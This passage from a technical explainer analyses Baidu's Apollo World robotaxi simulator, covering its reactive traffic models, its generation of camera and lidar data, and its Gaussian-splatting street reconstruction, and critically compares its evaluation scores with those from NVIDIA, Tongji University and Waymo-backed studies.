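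This worry is more serious because Agent Dynamics, in default mode, takes the most likely move. Suppose that 95 out of 100 drivers would brake for the robotaxi in this situation and five would notice it too late. Even if the network has learned these proportions correctly from its recordings, the van will normally brake every time, and the five inattentive drivers never appear.

The training data have a related gap, because they only show how people behave around Apollo Go's cars as those cars actually drive. If the cars rarely cut in sharply, the recordings contain few examples of how people respond to a sharp cut-in. When a software update makes the robotaxi drive worse in a way the recordings rarely cover, the network has to extrapolate how people would react.

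Baidu did not test the objection, but a team at Tongji University in Shanghai ran a similar comparison on other driving software and separated the collisions by fault. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt recorded streets in 3D and had four publicly available end-to-end driving models drive through them. Each model drove each episode twice, once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, for 656 pairs in total. The reactive cars followed their recorded paths and speeds until something blocked them, then braked according to a fixed car-following rule.

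When reactive traffic replaced replay, collisions that were not the driving model's fault fell from 195 to 9, and collisions that were its fault rose from 113 to 139. The rise was about four percentage points of all episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of two points to a rise of ten. Li and colleagues state in their abstract that replay undercounts collisions caused by the ego vehicle, but the data do not establish this because the interval includes zero. If reactive traffic had hidden many of the driving model's mistakes, the collisions that were its fault should have fallen. The data make a large effect of this kind unlikely, at least for this traffic model.

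The Tongji team blamed the ego vehicle for every collision unless it was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under this rule, a robotaxi that pulls out right in front of a van is not at fault when the van runs into its rear. This is one of the cases the objection is about, and it would be among the collisions that reactive traffic removed. Under replay, 98% of the collisions that the team counted as not the ego vehicle's fault were rear-end collisions. Only 6% followed hard braking by the ego vehicle, and the team's typical example is an ego vehicle that slows down while the replayed car behind it keeps going. Most were therefore probably artefacts of replay, but the paper does not report how many followed a close cut-in.

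The result does not apply directly to Baidu, because the Tongji team's simulated drivers only brake when their path is blocked, while Baidu's have learned to avoid collisions in many ways. In one of Baidu's demonstrations, a rider on a two-wheeler emerges in front of the robotaxi, which slows almost to a stop while the rider backs up. The scene ends safely, but a viewer cannot tell whether the robotaxi's braking would have prevented a collision if the rider had stayed put. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that their traffic matches real driving, and Baidu has not shown this either.

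The choice of traffic model can change which driving software appears better. Peng and colleagues tested planners, the driving software that chooses a car's path, in difficult scenes with two kinds of reactive traffic. When the other cars followed a fixed rule, a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed scored 75 out of 100, and PlanTF, which had learned from human driving, scored 60. When a trained network controlled the traffic, PDM-Closed fell to 67 and PlanTF rose to 73.

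Peng and colleagues make a good case that the learned traffic is fairer. The recorded human drive scored only 69 among the rule-following cars and 86 among the learned ones, so the rule-based traffic was probably penalising normal driving. But planners trained on human driving may also have an advantage in traffic trained the same way. Apollo Go's end-to-end software could have the same advantage in Baidu's simulator if the software and the simulated traffic were trained on data from the same fleet.

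### Making the traffic less forgiving

Engineers can look for hidden mistakes by repeating a scene with drivers who are less willing to give way. They might find, for example, that the robotaxi completes a turn safely only when oncoming drivers are patient. Agent Dynamics varies the drivers' behaviour by choosing at random among its more likely segments, and controls can shift the odds. One control favours faster movement, harder acceleration and sharper turns. Another favours moves that bring an agent closer to the ego vehicle or leave less time before a collision.

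Baidu's team tested three settings on a selection of busy scenes. The ego-collision rate was 2.1% with the most conservative agents, 3.8% with the default agents and 15.6% with the most aggressive ones. The controls clearly work, and the default agents are not the most conservative available. That answers part of the objection, since the collision rate would not vary sevenfold if the simulated traffic always yielded.

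The rates do not show how safely the robotaxi drives. The team calls this an offline evaluation, as it does the tests on recorded data, so the autonomy stack may not have been driving. If the ego vehicle was following its recorded path, it could not have braked or swerved, and the 15.6% would mainly measure how aggressively the agents behaved. Even if the stack was in control, engineers would need to know which setting resembles the traffic in a given city, and Baidu has not matched the settings to real drivers. It also does not explain how the aggressive setting works with the checks, which could replace an aggressive move with a safer one just before it causes a collision.

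When an aggressive agent hits the robotaxi, the cause may be a mistake by the robotaxi or a manoeuvre that no real driver would attempt. Baidu's team acknowledges at the end of the technical report that it has no reliable automatic way to distinguish the two, and lists developing one as future work. Unrealistic behaviour can also let bad software pass, for example when a simulated car brakes unrealistically quickly and avoids a collision. Engineers are more likely to investigate a failure than a pass.

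### Adding traffic as the car moves

A recording contains only the road users that the original car detected. If the robotaxi turns left where the recorded car went straight, it soon reaches streets where the simulator has no traffic. Agent Generation adds traffic to these streets. It can also create all the traffic in a scene from only a map and the robotaxi's position.

The network has a fixed number of slots, each of which can hold one agent. Known slots hold agents already in the scene, generated slots hold new ones, and the simulator ignores the rest. Engineers choose how many new agents to add by setting the number of generated slots, and can restrict these agents to certain lanes, such as those along the robotaxi's route. Each new agent comes with a current state, six past positions and headings, and a goal. Agent Dynamics needs a history and a goal to move an agent, so it can take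 over immediately.

The simulator places new road users only outside the areas that the robotaxi's sensors have already shown to be empty, which it works out from the sensor data it has generated for the car. A cyclist may come out from behind a parked bus, or a car may approach from a side road, but neither should appear in the open lane ahead. During training, Baidu's team removed selected road users from recorded scenes, including some that were hidden or about to enter from a junction, and had the network fill them in from the rest of the scene.

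Agent Generation is a flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model. It fills the generated slots with random numbers and gradually turns these into plausible positions, speeds, sizes and goals. An ordinary flow model predicts the direction of change at one instant, so it has to take many small steps, like a walker who checks a compass every few metres. Baidu's team used a method called MeanFlow, which predicts the average change over a longer stretch:

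z_r = z_t − (t − r) × u

Here z_t is the unfinished scene at time *t*, which runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished scene). Each step turns z_t into z_r, and *u* is the predicted average change per unit of time between *t* and *r*. Because *u* covers the full interval, the network needs only a few steps. Known agents stay fixed throughout. A separate part of the network then uses each new agent's size and motion to classify it, for example as a car or a pedestrian.

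### How plausible the added traffic is

Baidu's team tested Agent Generation on 296,696 scenes with 7.45 million agents, or about 25 per scene. It applied the same checks to generated and recorded agents:

| Check | Recorded | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Regular path | 98.70% | 99.40% |
| Plausible speed and acceleration | 96.33% | 95.84% |
| Safe distance in the recent past | 99.72% | 99.42% |
| Coverage of behaviour types | 100% | 99.40% |
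| Diversity score | 100% | 92.00% |

The path check looks for jumps between positions, sudden reversals of direction, movement that does not fit the agent's heading, and agents far from the road. Generated agents passed it more often than real ones, but that does not make them more realistic. The limit for a jump, for example, is the 99th percentile of the recorded data, so some real road users will fail. Some of these unusual paths, which are rarer in generated traffic, are probably tracking errors, but others may show real people behaving strangely, and a safety test should include that behavior.

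The safe-distance check measures the share of agent pairs that stayed at least half a metre apart. This share was above 99% in both generated and recorded traffic, but pairs came too close about twice as often in generated traffic (0.58%) as in recorded traffic (0.28%).

Coverage of behaviour types is an easy test. There are only three types (standing still, moving straight and turning), and a type counts as covered on a given road layout if it appears there at all. The diversity score is more demanding, because it also compares how often each type occurs. It combines the coverage *C* with a similarity *S*:

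diversity = 2CS / (C + S)

The team does not report *S*, but a diversity score of 92.00% and a coverage of 99.40% imply that it is about 86%. The mix of standing, straight-moving and turning traffic therefore differs noticeably from that in the recordings, which is hard to see from the nearly perfect coverage. Rare road layouts may account for part of the difference, since there are few recordings of them to compare with.

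The team also measured how well generated vehicles fitted the road, both when the network created a whole scene and when it completed an existing one:

| Problem | Whole scene | Completed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Off the road | 1.32% | 1.20% |
| Facing the wrong way | 3.38% | 3.87% |
| Overlapping with another agent | 2.36% | 2.30% |
| Average heading error | 2.37° | 1.70° |

A moving vehicle counts as off the road if its centre is more than four metres from the middle of the nearest lane. The wrong-way rate is the share of the remaining moving vehicles that face against their lane's direction. Giving the network the surrounding traffic as input helped it align vehicles with their lanes, but slightly more vehicles faced the wrong way.

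Unlike the previous table, this one has no column for recorded traffic, so it doesn't show how many real vehicles would count as driving the wrong way. That number could be surprisingly high. Real vehicles sometimes drive on the wrong side to pass an obstacle, and in a junction the nearest lane on the map may not be the one a car is following. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, 4.36% of recorded vehicles counted as off the road under their definition. Some of Baidu's wrong-way vehicles may therefore be harmless.

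Overlaps are harder to excuse, because two vehicles cannot start a simulation in the same place. Agent Dynamics would have to continue from an impossible situation, and the robotaxi might meet an unrealistic blocked lane or sudden swerve. Longer drives include more placement errors. At the measured rate for completed scenes, a trip past 300 generated moving vehicles would include about a dozen facing the wrong way. The technical report describes checks on how agents move, but none that would remove a badly placed agent before it joins the traffic.

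## Generating camera and lidar data

Agent Dynamics and Agent Generation produce a list of positions, sizes and headings. Apollo Go's autonomy stack cannot drive from this list because it needs camera images and lidar measurements ten times a second. Apollo World's diffusion model, which Baidu calls Generative World, generates this data from either layouts or views of a street rebuilt in 3D. Layouts require only a map and the traffic, so the model can also use them to generate data for streets that Baidu has never rebuilt.

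### The sensors and their layouts

The simulated robotaxi has ten cameras and four lidars. Six cameras have ordinary lenses, with fields of view that range from about 70 degrees at the front and rear to 120 degrees for those facing backward along the sides. The other four have fisheye lenses with fields of view of about 190 degrees and cover the area close to the car. Each lidar covers 120 degrees and overlaps its neighbours by about 30, so together they cover the full circle around the car.

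According to *Apollo World*, Generative World represents a lidar scan as an image. Each row is a beam's vertical angle, and each column is a horizontal direction. Each pixel stores the distance to the nearest surface, whether a pulse returned, and how strong the return was. A colour image also has three numbers per pixel, so after a small conversion the same pretrained network can compress both lidar scans and camera images.

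The simulator draws a separate layout for each of the 14 sensors, adjusted for the sensor's position and lens distortion. The layout shows lane lines, road edges, crosswalks and a 3D box for every road user. When Agent Dynamics moves a van half a metre to the left, the van's box shifts in every layout that includes it. The network has to generate details missing from the layouts, such as the van's colour and the buildings behind it, without a reference unless earlier frames show them.

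Baidu's list of what a layout contains does not mention traffic lights. Agent Dynamics receives their state as an input, so simulated drivers can stop on red, but the robotaxi's camera images have to show the same red. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar generator whose layouts do include traffic lights and signs. Baidu's list may be incomplete, because the team also writes that the layouts fixed the positions of overhead signs in one demonstration. If the layouts do lack traffic lights, the network could generate a green light while the cross traffic has right of way, and the robotaxi would be blamed for the collision.

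### Weather and light

A text prompt sets the time of day, the weather and the type of surroundings. Baidu's team generated one stretch of road on a clear day, in heavy rain, at night and in snow, using the same layouts and random starting noise. The team also supplied an opening image matching each prompt for the ordinary cameras but not for the fisheye cameras or lidars, so the weather in those came from the prompt and the other cameras. In the rainy version, the road became reflective and the lidar lost many points on the wet surface around the car, because standing water reflects the pulses away. The truck ahead and the other vehicles were in the same positions in all four versions.

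Engineers can use this to check whether software that brakes for a truck by day also brakes for it at night when nothing else in the scene changes. They could not repeat a scene this exactly on a real road.

However, the prompt changes only what the sensors record. Baidu does not list weather among the inputs of Agent Dynamics, so simulated drivers may follow each other as closely in a snowstorm as in sunshine. Baidu also describes no link between the prompt and the model of the robotaxi's mechanics. The car will brake on snow as if the road were dry unless engineers adjust that model separately.

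### Why the sensors have to agree

In another of Baidu's demonstrations, a white saloon overtakes the robotaxi on the left. At 1.2 seconds it is behind the robotaxi and appears in the left-rear camera. At three seconds it is alongside, and the left-rear, left fisheye and left-front cameras each show part of it. By six seconds only the left-front camera shows it. Throughout, the lidar on that side has to register a car-sized surface where the cameras show the car.

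If the network generated each stream separately, the saloon might turn grey between one camera and the next, or the lidar might put its door half a metre closer than the images do. Driving software that combines data from both sensors could then track two cars instead of one, or swerve to avoid a door that isn't there. The error would come from the simulator but look like a fault in the driving software.

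The layouts prevent the worst of this because they all come from the same 3D boxes. But a box gives no colour and only a rough shape, and trees, walls and parked bicycles may have no box. For these, the network has to pass information between sensors.

It does so through attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which parts of its input to combine. The network divides each sensor's compressed data into small patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Most of its layers combine patches from one sensor only. In selected layers, a patch also receives information from every sensor with an overlapping view at the same moment:

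u′ = u + W Σ_q w_q v_q

Here *u* and *u′* are the patch's lists of numbers before and after the exchange, and W is a learned matrix. Each patch *q* of the overlapping sensors contributes information v_q with weight w_q, and the weights add up to 1.

The network sets the weights by comparing the patches' contents and their sensing rays. A sensing ray is a line from the sensor in the direction the patch covers. If a ray from the left-rear camera and one from the left lidar both pass through the saloon's door, the network can learn to give that pair of patches a large weight. The door's colour can then carry over from one camera to the next, and the images can influence the lidar's distances.

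This is a weaker guarantee than BEVWorld's, Baidu's earlier system, which produced its images and distances from a single 3D block. A ray has no end point, so two rays can also pass through the same bush behind the saloon, and the network has to learn which surface they both hit. In return, Generative World doesn't have to compress fine detail from 14 sensors into one grid.

The demonstration looks good, but Baidu published no measurement of how well the sensors agree, and its scores rate images and lidar separately. Other researchers have measured such agreement. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for driving world models, uses software to look for matching details where neighbouring cameras overlap. Li and colleagues, the Tongji University team that compared replayed and reactive traffic, checked whether repairing simulated images had moved anything out of line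 with the lidar and found a typical shift of 0.05 pixels.

### Three stages of training

Baidu trained Generative World on 55,000 scenes of 30 seconds each, or roughly 458 hours of driving. At ten frames a second, that makes about 16.5 million frames, less than 1.5% as many as the traffic networks were trained on. Each frame has ten camera images and four lidar scans. The team selected the scenes for variety in weather, light, surroundings and traffic, and followed a training recipe that NVIDIA had published with OmniDreams.

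Training begins with whole clips. The team mixes a compressed clip *z* with random noise *ε*:

z_σ = (1 − σ)z + σε

At σ = 0 the clip is clean, and at σ = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture along with the layouts and the prompt, and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the clean clip towards the noise. To generate a new clip, it starts from pure noise and moves the opposite way in small steps. The team averages the errors for ordinary cameras, fisheye cameras and lidar separately before combining them, so that no sensor type dominates just because it has more data.

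At this point every frame can still influence every other one. The second stage meets Baidu's causality requirement by restricting the network to present and past frames. Each frame in a training clip also gets its own noise level, so the network often has to restore a very noisy frame using cleaner earlier ones. This resembles generation, where the network builds each new frame from finished ones.

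The earlier frames in this exercise come from real recordings, but in a simulation the network generates them itself, so errors can build up as they did in Agent Dynamics. The third stage uses a similar remedy. The network generates a clip step by step from its own output, and the team corrects the result.

The corrections come from two copies of the whole-clip model. One, the teacher, stays fixed. The other, the critic, keeps training on the generator's clips and so learns what they typically look like, flaws included. The team adds noise to a generated clip and has both copies estimate the clean version. The generator's target is then

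target = generated clip + (teacher's estimate − critic's estimate) / scale

where the scale keeps the size of the correction steady. If the generator's vans go blurry after five seconds, the critic's estimate will be blurry too, while the teacher's will be sharper. The difference between them pushes the generator towards sharper vans. Both copies process the complete clip from all sensors, so they can also correct errors that build up late.

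### From 35 steps to four

The whole-clip model removes noise in 35 steps, each a full pass through a large network. This would make closed-loop driving very slow, because the autonomy stack cannot choose its next action until the images arrive. In the third stage, the generator learns to remove noise in a few larger steps. The finished version uses four steps, and NVIDIA's version uses two.

The fast version also stores its intermediate results for earlier frames so it doesn't have to process them again, but it keeps results for only a limited number of frames. If the robotaxi drives around the block, the stored results may no longer include the shop on the corner, and the network might generate a different shopfront the second time. A simulated street that changes this way lacks persistence, one of the three quality measures Baidu proposed in Shenzhen. Views of a rebuilt street avoid the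 problem because they show the same shop each time.

### How to read the scores

Baidu's main score for images is FID, the Fréchet inception distance that the BEVWorld team also used. An image-recognition network first turns every real and every generated image into a list of features. FID then compares the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the real and generated images. The matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary around those averages, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. A score of zero means the averages and the variation match exactly. Fréchet video distance (FVD) applies the same calculation to features from a network that processes video, so it also responds to flicker and unnatural motion.

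FID and FVD do not compare each generated image with the real image of the same moment. Neither score would change if the network swapped the contents of two clips, so that each showed the other's street.

For lidar, the team uses a similar distance between collections of scans, but also the Chamfer distance, which does compare each scan with its real counterpart. A common version is

Chamfer distance = ½ (average distance from each generated point to the nearest real point + average distance from each real point to the nearest generated point)

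The distance is averaged over the whole scan, which is usually mostly road surface and buildings. If a car accounts for 2% of the points and all of them lie a metre from the nearest correct point, the average rises by only about two centimetres. A generated building that differs from the real one can also raise the distance without doing any harm, because a simulator doesn't need to predict what stands on a street it has no data on.

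### What the fast version loses and gains

Baidu's team tested both versions on 200 scenes that it had kept out of training. Each test was a ten-second clip that started from one real frame, which did not count towards the score. Lower is better in every row except the share of correct lidar returns:

| Measure | Whole-clip version, 35 steps | Fast version, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cameras, FID | 11.0 | 11.2 |
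| Ordinary cameras, FVD | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| Fisheye cameras, FID | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Fisheye cameras, FVD | 48.7 | 43.4 |
| Lidar, distance between collections | 66.74 | 56.96 |
| Lidar, Chamfer distance | 0.275 m | 0.333 m |
| Lidar, correct returns (F1) | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Lidar, error in pulse strength | 4.51 | 4.46 |

The F1 score combines missed and invented returns into one figure, where 1 is perfect. The last row compares the distribution of pulse strengths at similar distances.

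The fast version loses surprisingly little, given that it takes a ninth of the steps and cannot look ahead. Its largest losses are in FVD on ordinary camera video, which is 16% worse, and Chamfer distance, which is 21% worse. It does better on fisheye video and on the distance between collections of lidar scans. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since the test has only 200 clips and Baidu gives no margins of error.

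The fast version's lidar scans are more typical of real scans as a group, but individually they are further from the right distances. This is probably because the third training stage rewards clips that look typical of real ones and does not compare them with a particular recording. For a driving test, the Chamfer distance, which measures the error in individual scans, matters more than how typical the scans are as a group, because a robotaxi has to stop before it hits the particular vehicle in front of it.

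Basant and colleagues describe the aim of this stage as minimising the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises a generator heavily for producing clips unlike any real ones but only lightly for leaving out rare kinds. Unusual sights, such as a load hanging off a lorry, could therefore become even rarer in the fast version, with little effect on average scores.

NVIDIA also reports results after the second stage, which Baidu does not. FVD was 26.8 for NVIDIA's whole-clip model and rose to 31.7 once the model had to generate in time order. After the third stage, in which the model trained on its own output, FVD fell to 24.8. The accuracy of a vehicle detector on the generated images fell from 0.378 to 0.221 and then rose to 0.400. NVIDIA's team notes that part of the recovery came from using a carefully selected set of training clips in the third stage.

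Even with the repair, quality declines as a clip gets longer. Basant and colleagues scored 20-second clips in four five-second parts. With an improved teacher that had learned from longer clips, FVD rose from 95.5 in the first part to 268.4 in the last. With the original teacher, it rose from 109.3 to 409.2. Baidu gives a single score for its ten-second clips, which does not show how quickly quality declines, and a complete robotaxi trip takes many minutes.

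Baidu's test was easier than real use in two ways. The network had to reproduce recorded drives, so the robotaxi always followed its recorded path, whereas closed-loop simulation is meant for cases where it leaves that path. The team also scored only lidar points between 3 and 70 metres from the sensor, which excludes a pedestrian two metres from the bumper.

### The comparison with OmniDreams

Baidu's team compared its model with NVIDIA's on images from the front camera:

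| Model | Whole-clip FID | Whole-clip FVD | Fast FID | Fast FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDreams | 12.83 | 55.64 | 13.53 | 61.45 |
| Apollo World | 9.01 | 38.75 | 9.47 | 43.24 |

Baidu's scores are about 30% lower in every column. The team had to limit the test to one camera because NVIDIA had publicly released only its single-camera model.

To make the comparison fair, Baidu reasonably retrained NVIDIA's model, OmniDreams, on Baidu's data. Otherwise, OmniDreams would have scored badly just for producing images in the style of NVIDIA's cameras. OmniDreams also had the advantage of earlier training on about 21,000 hours of driving. Baidu's model had the harder task because it generated 13 other streams at the same time.

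Still, Baidu's engineers developed their own model on this data and adapted OmniDreams to it with its published settings. They do not say how long they retrained OmniDreams or whether they looked for better settings. The published settings probably included NVIDIA's two steps instead of Baidu's four, which would put the fast version of OmniDreams at a disadvantage. But the gap is just as wide between the whole-clip versions, so the number of steps cannot be the main reason for it.

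The result suggests that Baidu's images resemble the recordings more closely than a retrained OmniDreams's images do on Baidu's roads and through Baidu's front camera. It does not show which system is better in general. OmniDreams has an FVD of 24.8 on NVIDIA's data and 61.45 on Baidu's, so the choice of data, and perhaps the details of the calculation, can affect the FVD more than the difference between the models does.

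### How driving software reacts to generated data

All of these scores measure how closely generated data resembles recorded data. In a useful simulator, the autonomy stack should also respond to a generated version of a scene as it would to the real one. *ZYT-World* (2026), a paper on another driving simulator, calls image and video scores "diagnostic proxies for simulator suitability" and says that they cannot replace tests that have driving software in the loop. Baidu has let its stack drive on generated data, but the technical report does not compare the stack's decisions on real and generated versions of the same scenes.

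Researchers have made this comparison for other systems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Drive&Gen*, a study that Waymo supported, built a video generator that also works from boxes and road maps. They showed the same end-to-end planner real videos and generated versions of the same scenes, and measured how far its planned path was, on average, from the one the car had really taken over the next five seconds. They also generated versions without the boxes, in which other cars could appear anywhere, and versions in rain and at night:

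| Video | FVD | Planner's average error | Scenes with no detectable change in plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 0.755 | – |
| Generated, same conditions | 39.89 | 0.859 | 69.62% |
| Generated without boxes | 38.97 | 1.122 | 55.28% |
| Generated as rain | 151.25 | 0.874 | 69.28% |
| Generated as night | 493.37 | 0.876 | 67.66% |

Removing the boxes put traffic in the wrong places and increased the planner's error by 31%, yet FVD improved slightly. Turning day into night made FVD twelve times worse but hardly affected the planner. The night scenes worsened FVD because night drives were rare in the recordings, while the misplaced cars did not because they looked like normal traffic. A low FVD for Apollo World is therefore not evidence that its cars are where the layouts put them.

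The last column comes from a statistical test. For each scene, Wang and colleagues had the planner produce ten paths from the real video and ten from the generated one. They then shuffled the twenty paths into two new groups 1,000 times and counted how often the new groups differed at least as much as the original two. A scene failed if this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, so only about 95% of scenes would pass even if the planner reacted identically to both videos.

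The authors call 69.62% a broadly similar response. That seems generous, since 55.28% of scenes passed even with cars in arbitrary places, presumably because the traffic made no difference to the plan in many of them. Correct boxes closed only about a third of the gap between 55.28% and 95%. However, the videos were only 128 by 128 pixels and less than two seconds long, and newer generators should do better.

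Li and colleagues ran a similar test with images from recorded streets they rebuilt in 3D. This should be easier than generating images from layouts, because the real buildings and road surface are already there. Two public end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, still planned paths that differed from those they planned on real images by an average of 0.41 and 0.38 metres respectively. UniAD's object detection accuracy fell from 0.380 to 0.265.

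Their results also suggest that better-looking images help some driving models much more than others. Compared with OmniRe, an earlier reconstruction method, their system cut FID from 47.2 to 16.9. VAD's detection accuracy rose from 0.107 to 0.170, but UniAD's barely changed, from 0.263 to 0.265. Baidu would have to test its own driving software to find out which of the two it resembles.

Liang and colleagues let two planners, UniAD and VAD, drive in generated worlds. They report that almost every world model they tested led to collisions or cars leaving the road, including models whose videos looked realistic. They attribute these failures to the generated worlds, but the planners probably contributed. In the Tongji tests, these two planners and two others caused a collision in about a fifth of the episodes with reactive traffic. The finding by Liang's team on perception is easier to interpret.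 Networks trained on real data lost up to 30 to 50% of their accuracy in detecting objects or labelling the road when they worked on generated video, even when the video looked good.

The most encouraging result comes from NVIDIA, where Basant and colleagues tested four driving models in 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, once with images from OmniDreams and once with images from rebuilt streets. The rebuilt streets stood in for real recordings, which is reasonable because the team counted incidents only while the car was within four metres of its recorded path. The four models ranked in the same order both times, based on collisions and departures from the road.

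The matching order is useful to an engineer who wants to know which of two software versions is better. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three of the four were the same model with four, two or one of its cameras switched on, and fewer cameras unsurprisingly led to more incidents. The order can also match when the incident rates differ, and a company needs the rates to know whether its cars are safe enough.

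None of these studies is conclusive for Apollo Go, whose stack uses lidar as well as cameras. In the Tongji tests, repairing the simulated images brought the camera-only planners' plans 27 to 55% closer to their plans on real images, but made little difference to the one planner that also used lidar. If Apollo Go's stack relies on lidar as much as that planner did, the fast version's 21% loss in lidar accuracy may matter more than any of its image scores. Baidu could test this by running the stack on the real and generated versions of its 200 test scenes and comparing the objects it detects and the paths it plans.

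## Rebuilding real streets from recorded drives

When the network is given a layout, it has to make up most of the street. For some places that Apollo Go's cars have recorded, Baidu's team has built a 3D copy of the real street. Views of that copy can guide the generator in place of the layout's drawn boxes and lines.

### How Gaussian splatting works

Baidu's copies use Gaussian splatting, a method that represents a scene as a large number of soft, coloured blobs in 3D space. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues introduced it in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). Each blob has a position, a length along each of three axes, an orientation, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. It is densest at its centre *μ* and fades outwards:

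G(x) = e^(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

The matrix Σ combines the blob's three lengths and its orientation. A flat, wide blob can cover a patch of road, and a long, thin one can form part of a lamp post.

To draw the scene from any position, a program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours from front to back. BEVWorld's decoder uses the same blending rule. A blob contributes a lot to the final colour if it is opaque and nothing opaque lies in front of it.

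Fitting the blobs to a real place starts with photographs. Software matches details across them to work out where the cameras were, which also produces a sparse set of 3D points. Each point becomes a blob. The program then draws the scene from the position of one of the photographs, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. It repeats this thousands of times. Every 100 rounds, it copies small blobs and splits large ones where the picture is still wrong, and deletes those that have become almost transparent. Kerbl and colleagues ended up with one to five million blobs per scene.

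The method is also fast, drawing 134 images a second on one set of scenes, while the best earlier method took at least ten seconds per image. Simulating Apollo Go's ten cameras takes 100 images for every second of driving, so the earlier method would have been far too slow.

The photographs determine the blobs only for the surfaces they show. If a camera recorded only one side of a parked van, no photograph determines the blobs on the other side. Kerbl and colleagues found streaks and blotches in poorly observed regions and in views that overlapped little with the original photographs.

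### Separating the street from its traffic

The original method assumed that nothing in the scene moved. Baidu's team therefore sorts the blobs into groups, according to *Apollo World*. One group is the background, which stays fixed. The ego vehicle has its own group because the cameras can see parts of its body. Each of the other road users also has its own group. A separate model supplies the sky. The team starts most blobs from lidar points, which give true distances, and uses tracked boxes to assign points to road users.

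The blobs of a car keep their positions relative to the car:

position in the street = R(t) × position on the car + T(t)

R(t) is the car's orientation at time *t*, and T(t) is its location. During fitting, both come from the recording, with small corrections. In a simulation, Agent Dynamics supplies them, so when the simulated van brakes earlier than the real one did, all its blobs stop earlier too. Pedestrians bend as they walk, so the team attaches their blobs to a jointed model of the human body.

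Moving a road user can expose parts of it that no camera recorded. If a car was filmed only from behind, the reconstruction has no headlights to show when the car turns around. Cars copied from another recording may not match the colours and lighting of the new street, and they often cast no shadow, according to the NVIDIA paper *DiffusionHarmonizer* (Zhang, Tóthová and colleagues, 2026).

### One scene for cameras and lidar

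The program renders both camera images and lidar scans from the same blobs. To work out where a blob appears and how large it looks, it takes the blob's centre and six points around it and calculates where the camera or lidar would register them. This also works for fisheye images without straightening them first. The program also corrects for the sensor's movement during a scan. *SplatAD* (2024), which introduced joint camera and lidar rendering with Gaussian splatting, says a typical full lidar sweep takes up to 100 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

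For a lidar beam, the program averages the distances of the blobs along it, using the same weights as for colour. At the edge of a van, this can put a point in empty air. If half of the weight belongs to the van at 10 metres and half to a wall at 30, the average is 20 metres. The program therefore also calculates a median, the distance at which the accumulated weight reaches one half. When the two differ by more than half a metre, it uses the median, which here is 10 metres, the distance to the van.

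The road surface needs special care because distant beams strike it at a shallow angle. With a lidar two metres above the road, a five-centimetre error in the surface height shifts a point 40 metres away by about a metre. Baidu's team penalises ground blobs that grow too thick or too long.

The images and distances come from the same blobs, so a door should be in the same place in both. Layout-based generation cannot guarantee this.

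### From one street to a district

A single recording follows one route, so the team combines many drives to cover a larger area. They remove moving objects from the lidar scans, then align the drives by matching the scans. They also divide the area into blocks. Each junction is a block, and the roads between junctions form rectangular blocks of similar length. The team fits each block to frames from inside it and from a margin around it, so neighbouring blocks share some frames.

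The team builds one set of shapes from all the drives through a block, but lighting, exposure and weather differ between visits. Each drive gets a learned list of numbers that changes the colours but not the shapes, so the same street can appear as it did on a bright morning or a grey afternoon. Baidu does not explain what happens to a construction barrier that was there during only some of the drives.

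Where blocks overlap, the program draws the view from each and mixes the images. The weight of block *i* is

wᵢ = (dᵢ + ε)⁻² / Σⱼ (dⱼ + ε)⁻²

where dᵢ is the distance to the area that only block *i* covers and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A car 10 metres from one block's own area and 20 metres from the other's gets a mixture of 80% and 20%. If the blocks place a lamp post a few centimetres apart, the mixture could show two faint posts. The shared frames should make this less likely, but Baidu has published no measurements of the joins.

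A simulated car can use the blocks to drive a route that nobody recorded. If one Apollo Go car crossed a junction from south to north and another crossed it from west to east, a simulated car can enter from the south and turn right, even if no real car made that turn. It cannot enter a street missing from the recordings, because there are no blobs to draw there.

Unlike reconstruction, layout-based generation can test a robotaxi in a district before the fleet has driven there. But a layout doesn't include hedges, while a reconstruction shows them where they really are. If a hedge hides the side road at a real junction, the generator may produce an open view, and the robotaxi would notice an approaching car much sooner than it could in reality.

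*CARLA-GS* (2026), a paper on simulating rare driving situations, says that diffusion models may invent structures and struggle to keep geometry strictly consistent. It also says that basic Gaussian splatting does not guarantee stable geometry or physically consistent interactions.

### The comparison on nuScenes

Baidu's team tested its reconstruction on ten sequences from nuScenes, the public dataset that the BEVWorld team also used. It fitted the blobs to every other frame and tried to reproduce the frames in between. The rivals' results come from *SplatAD*, which used the same sequences and the same split:

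| Measure | Apollo World | SplatAD | NeuRAD | UniSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (higher is better) | 28.36 | 27.54 | 26.17 | 22.66 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.884 | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.743 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.248 | 0.302 | 0.312 | 0.414 |
| Lidar depth error | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Pulse-strength error | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| Correct on missing returns | 93.7% | 93.8% | 93.1% | – |

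Three other methods, all without full lidar simulation, had lower PSNR than NeuRAD. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares each image with the real one pixel by pixel. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

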